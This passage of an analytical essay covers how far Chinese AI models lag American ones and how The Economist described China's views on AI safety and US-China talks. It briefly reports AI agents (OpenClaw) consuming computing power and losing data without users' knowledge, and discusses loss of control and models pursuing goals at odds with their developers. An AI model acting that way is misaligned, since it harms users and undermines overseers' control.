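| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mostly agentic tasks and programming | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General capability | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average for 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, adjusted for comparison over time | 93 days |

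The estimates differ partly because Chinese models are better at some tasks than others. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, but on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The estimates also depend on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train their models for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

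A model's lag also grows after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no open-weight model had beaten it in those 29 days. Journalists usually write about the gap just after a Chinese release, when it is smallest, and The Economist did so in June and July.

The gap at release does seem to have narrowed. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. The R1 figure is longer than the "weeks" The Economist reported in January 2025 because Raschka counts up to the day the weights became public, and DeepSeek had demonstrated its first reasoning model two months before that. In July 2026 The Economist, citing Epoch, said the best open-weight models were "a matter of months" behind, which agrees with every estimate in the table.

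### A small gap with far fewer chips

America's lead in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to America since 2022 and about 10% to China. They also report that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, America's sevenfold lead equals nearly three doublings, so China would be about two years behind if a country's models depended only on the chips inside its borders.

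Chinese chips are unlikely to close this gap soon. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are slower and less efficient than Nvidia's, and Huawei makes fewer of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied performance by output and put Huawei's total at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

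One reason Chinese models are only a few months behind is that Chinese laboratories use chips outside China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that the laboratories still train their most advanced models largely on recent Nvidia-class hardware that they reach through partners abroad. A chip in Malaysia counts as Malaysian in import statistics even if a company in Beijing rents it.

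It also costs less to follow than to lead, because the leader pays for experiments that fail, while followers can see which methods worked and may also train on the answers of the leader's models. A company can also have enough chips to train one excellent model but too few to serve it to everyone. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because demand exceeded its capacity. The chip shortage limits how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, but neither limit directly lowers a model's benchmark score.

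The published gap also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 about three months after its release. If Anthropic held back Fable 5.1 for six weeks too, the lag would be about four and a half months. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks that American companies spend longer on safety testing, and that legal uncertainty in mid-2026 led them to hold back their strongest systems.

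For a government worried about military uses, a better measure is how long China will take to match America's best current model. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Extending only the steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave a lag of just under nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the ordinary gap could also widen to nine months, as America tightened its chip controls and tried to stop distillation.

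### Why China publishes its models

The July article ended by warning that China's open models might not be dependable for long, because Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign downloads. Whether Beijing would impose them depends on why Chinese companies publish their weights.

Releasing models openly is an obvious strategy for a company that is behind. It can't charge what the leader charges, and free downloads win users whom it lacks the chips to serve. American companies such as OpenAI and Google do much the same, publishing the weights of some models but keeping their most capable ones closed. If being behind is the whole explanation, Chinese companies should close their models as they catch up. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, calls it "an open question" whether China chose its approach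 or adapted to necessity.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, gave a commercial explanation in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once Moonshot publishes K3's weights, cloud companies can offer the model on chips they have already bought, while Moonshot continues to sell its own subscriptions and access. Chan thinks the chip shortage makes this more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

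The Chinese government has its own reasons to favour open models. At the Shanghai conference Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", and presented Chinese AI as help for poorer countries. A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster, was franker: "Benefit others in order to strengthen yourself." Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argued that capable, open and cheap models support China's bid to write international rules for AI, and noted that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. This influence would be worth more to Beijing if Chinese models reached the frontier.

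Users benefit whatever the motive, because neither government can cut off a copy of K3 that users run themselves. But users still can't inspect how Moonshot made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

The evidence that Beijing will end this openness is mixed. Chatham House cited reports that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. But laboratory heads told the Asia Society that nobody was pressing them to close their models, and Moonshot later published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

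If Beijing does impose limits, it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it could withhold the next version. Foreign users would then have a model that fell a little further behind the frontier each month.

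## How The Economist described China's attitude to AI safety

If Beijing stops foreigners from downloading Chinese models, it could be to protect Chinese know-how or because it has decided that powerful models are too dangerous to give away. Three articles in The Economist, one from August 2024 and two from spring 2026, discuss how seriously China takes those dangers. All three are reports rather than editorials.

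### Doomers and accelerationists

Western opponents of AI regulation often argue that Chinese developers face few restraints, so the West shouldn't slow down. In *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (August 2024), The Economist replied that the same argument was going on in China. It used "doomers" for people who think unchecked AI could threaten humanity's survival, and "accelerationists" for those who stress its benefits and want faster development.

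China's accelerationists held powerful posts. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, thought AI was as important as the Mao-era project to build long-range nuclear weapons. Yin Hejun, the science minister, wrote that development was China's greatest source of security.

Their opponents were mostly eminent scientists. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing award, computer science's highest prize, said in July 2024 that AI was a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, and Xue Lan, who chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance, also thought AI might threaten the human race. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences expected that AGI would eventually see people as people see ants.

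These opinions have more political influence than they would in America. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think-tank, explained that academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, while company bosses have less say than their American counterparts. The Economist also presented several signs that Xi himself was listening to the doomers.

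### What the signs were worth

The weakest sign is Xi's June 2024 letter to Yao praising his work on AI. Yao is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and graduates of his special class at Tsinghua University have founded leading AI startups. Xi therefore had good reason to praise Yao, whatever his own views on extinction.

The other signs are hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who asks for AI *anquan* may want to prevent a model from escaping human control, but may equally be worried about hackers or chatbots that criticise the party. Yin's slogan about development and security uses the same word, so an argument for faster development can sound like one for caution.

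In July 2024 the party's central committee held its third plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. Its report called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the party's own English version. The Economist took this as a reference to AI's potential to endanger humans. The clause's position supports that reading, because, as Sheehan pointed out, it comes in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and the report deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. The clause is the best evidence in the article, because it is a formal decision of the party and almost certainly isn't about censorship, but it doesn't specify which dangers the party had in mind.

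The party also prepared a study guide for its officials, which Xi "is said to have personally edited". It told them to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", and to regulate before things go wrong. It also said that AI must always be controllable, but "controllable" is also ambiguous. The Economist explained in 2026 that when Xi called for "controllable" AI in 2017, he meant technology made in China under the government's authority. The guide's warning that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" sounds more like a fear of runaway machines, but it could also be about national power.

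A national AI law planned for 2024 had dropped off the government's agenda. The Economist blamed a disagreement between ministries. The industry ministry wanted researchers to test models for threats to people, while the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development. Most security officials thought falling behind America was the bigger risk. This disagreement is good evidence that China's elite was divided, but it hardly shows that the doomers were winning.

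The Carnegie Endowment later linked the law's delay to a wider push for growth after ChatGPT showed that China was behind. The same push weakened the strict draft chatbot rules of April 2023, which required all training data and output to be true and accurate. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version that July was milder. The experts who had told The Economist that the regulator would not be strict were largely right.

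Sheehan agreed with The Economist that Chinese concern about extreme risks was growing, but was less sure what the leadership meant by it. One official explanation of the plenum's decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but not runaway AI. An article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, did call for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan also thought that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind America. The two accounts are not fully independent, because The Economist had interviewed Sheehan for its article.

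### Two forecasts from 2024

According to The Economist, Sheehan expected China to set up a safety institute like America's and Britain's to monitor the most advanced research. Sheehan was more cautious in his own article, mentioning only rumours that the government was seriously considering one while several agencies competed for control.

The forecast partly came true. In February 2025 Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes, and by May 2026 The Economist was calling Zeng Yi "the boss of Beijing's AI-safety institute". But the association is a network of existing universities and laboratories, not a government agency with its own testers, as the British institute is.

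The Economist also thought that the plenum's decision might lead to new restrictions on AI research, and said that China would go further than any other big country if it restricted the most advanced work. China hasn't done so. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments from July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group wrote that China still concentrated on the safety of applications and imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. Those rules would apply to finished models and wouldn't limit what laboratories could research.

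### Lobsters and lay-offs

By April 2026 The Economist was describing more everyday worries. *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026) opens in Shenzhen, where hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters to install OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer. People called this "lobster farming", after the software's mascot, and China soon had more users than any other country. Then some users lost data, and others found that their agents had used up a lot of computing power without their knowledge. Regulators worried about hackers and leaks, and banned the software in banks and other sensitive sectors. A small trade in paid "uninstallations" developed.

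The government's applications-first policy encourages free, quickly adopted software like OpenClaw, so The Economist saw the ban as a sign that officials faced harder trade-offs. But this trade-off was small, because Tencent and Alibaba lost some sales of computing power but the ban didn't slow any laboratory's work on better models.

The party is more concerned about jobs. A state think-tank found that the share of workers who worried that AI might replace them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Youth unemployment was 16%, about twice the American rate. Taxi drivers in Wuhan had petitioned the government to slow the spread of robotaxis, and Beijing's government ruled in December 2025 that companies could not dismiss workers on the grounds that AI had replaced them. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, added that officials also worry about public anxiety about AI, since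 frightened workers are a political risk even if few lose their jobs.

A month earlier, the New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) had instead emphasised that Chinese policymakers and the public were highly optimistic about AI. The Economist also noted that surveys consistently find Chinese people more optimistic than others. A worker can believe that AI will make China richer and still fear for his own job, so the two findings are compatible. But neither is much evidence of whether Chinese people fear extinction from AI.

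The Economist ended with a government adviser in Beijing, who said the party would put its technological goals first if it had to choose, because winning the AI race was "life or death". That is one anonymous opinion, but it matches what The Economist reported in 2024 about the security officials. It also makes Western accelerationists look less mistaken than they did in the earlier article. Chinese developers face restraints, but the government may drop them if they might make China lose the race.

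### Xi on losing control

In its April article, The Economist said that until recently China had paid "only glancing attention" to fears of a robot takeover, although in 2024 it had called the people with those fears increasingly influential. The new development seemed to be that Xi had mentioned in a speech early in 2026, "perhaps for the first time", that people might lose technical control of the most advanced AI.

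Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that Xi had raised loss of control in January, but in a discussion of future technologies in general. If that was the speech The Economist meant, its description was a little too specific. By Arcesati's account, Xi first publicly applied the phrase to AI in particular in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. She thought it was still unclear whether he was worried about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

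A stronger warning came in November, when the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cited Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But the journal didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

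Other officials were still using *anquan* in its political sense. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) reported that in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power. That month the bosses of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that China dismissed the American alarm as "fearmongering". The Economist had imagined in 2024 that China would go further than anyone else to restrict research, but in 2026 the loudest calls for restraint came from American companies.

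Xi's language had nevertheless changed since 2024, and Lu offered a plausible reason. Officials could treat the dangers of frontier AI as distant while Chinese models lagged, but now their own companies were building models close to the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment similarly found that since 2017 the party had loosened its rules when it felt behind and tightened them when it felt strong. If this pattern holds, China will regulate its developers more as the gap with America narrows. The party may hesitate this time because the economy is weak, which it was not in earlier periods of tightening.

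### Three ways to co-operate

*AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), which The Economist published five days before Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, described worries that China shared with America. It argued that great powers had faced no such dilemma since the atomic bomb. Better models bring wealth and influence, but they also make cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control more likely, and neither country wants to slow down alone. The Economist's leader in January 2025 had used a nuclear comparison to justify withholding chips from China, but this article used one to raise the idea of arms control.

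The article presents America and China as more alike than the earlier articles do. The Trump administration had given up its hands-off approach after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company would not release it publicly, and was considering compulsory government checks on new models. China had long supported global rules, and its diplomats had even suggested a pause in development. Some Americans in the industry believed that the first country to build a self-improving model would gain an enormous strategic advantage, while Chinese experts tended to see AI as a source of growth, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". A country that sees AI this way should find safety rules easier to accept, because falling a few months behind would do it little harm. But this view is hard to reconcile with that of the adviser who had called the race "life or death"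 a month earlier.

The Economist described three possible forms of co-operation:

- **Dialogue.** Each government explains how it plans to manage the risks, as countries do in nuclear talks, so that neither misjudges the other. They could then write similar rules without negotiating them.
- **Common tests.** The two sides agree how to measure dangerous behaviour, or how to detect motives that conflict with those of a model's developers, but keep the results to themselves.
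- **A verified agreement.** They share the results too, and accept inspections or report data-centre activity to an umpire like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Both sides have a reason to keep their results from the common tests secret. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that safety-monitoring data are hard to distinguish from data that help develop AI, so exchanging results could give away technical secrets. But if the results stay private, neither side can tell whether the other ran the tests, or what it did when a model failed. A verified agreement solves that problem by requiring the kind of access that both governments are least willing to give.

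The Economist didn't mention that open weights make the exchange uneven. American researchers can already download and test published Chinese models, whereas Chinese researchers can't examine the weights of America's best models. China would therefore learn more than America from shared results, except those on models that Chinese companies had not yet released.

### Reasons for distrust

The Economist thought all three forms were "a long way off", partly because an earlier attempt had gone badly. In Geneva in 2024 America sent senior security officials and technical experts. China sent political officials who, according to people familiar with the talks, refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its export controls on chips. Americans could conclude that China didn't care about safety, but it is just as likely that China did care, saw that America wanted something, and asked for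 chips in return.

The Economist called Chinese laboratories "comparatively lax on safety", and reported that the documents published with DeepSeek's v4 model omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. It suggested that the companies lacked time or money for testing, or that their models were not yet powerful enough to be an existential threat. That last explanation became much weaker in July, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Zhipu's chief executive joined scientists in March 2024 in proposing limits that AI developers should not cross, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign an international set of safety commitments. But by November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

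Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that Chinese statements about AI safety were performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". This is probably wrong about the scientists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examined three of them and found that they had mostly spoken in Chinese, often to entirely Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing in 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain, and later signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. Zeng also makes his case in China, and told a forum in Beijing in July 2026 that there had always been a risk that AI would replace people and drive them extinct, according to Guancha (观察者网), a Chinese news site.

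The scientists' sincerity doesn't prove the government's, however, and their institutions don't always act on their fears. Huang's academy has produced little safety research, but the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, under Zhou Bowen, has produced a good deal, including much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Spending on such research is better evidence of concern than diplomats' statements in Geneva.

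Chinese suspicion of America is just as strong. The Economist described a "paranoia" that American laboratories use safety to control how the technology develops, and a fear that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain China's secrets. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the 19th century. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Asia Times reported that state media and commentators thought that America wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing, and that it would tighten its controls anyway.

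"Paranoia" is too strong a word for that last prediction. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, America tightened its controls by restricting Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres. The American government may have had good reasons, but anyone in Beijing who expected new restrictions to accompany safety talks was right.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

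The Beijing meeting in May produced little. China announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. America had issued no similar statement by the time the think-tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

The two leaders went further in September, when the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems that far exceed human ability.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"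 dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Without such rules, a government could decide that its own accident doesn't count, which would limit the channel's usefulness.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to Scott Bessent, America's treasury secretary, the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend a promise that Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. The extent is unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of no "major military operation" starting without a human, which would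 allow smaller attacks to start without one. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

In May The Economist thought the dialogue was a long way off, but by September it existed, at least on paper. The newspaper was right that the two governments would deal with each other directly before they accepted global rules. In Shenzhen Xi asked for co-ordination on safety while Trump opposed worldwide regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The governments have announced no common tests and no way to verify what either side does. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
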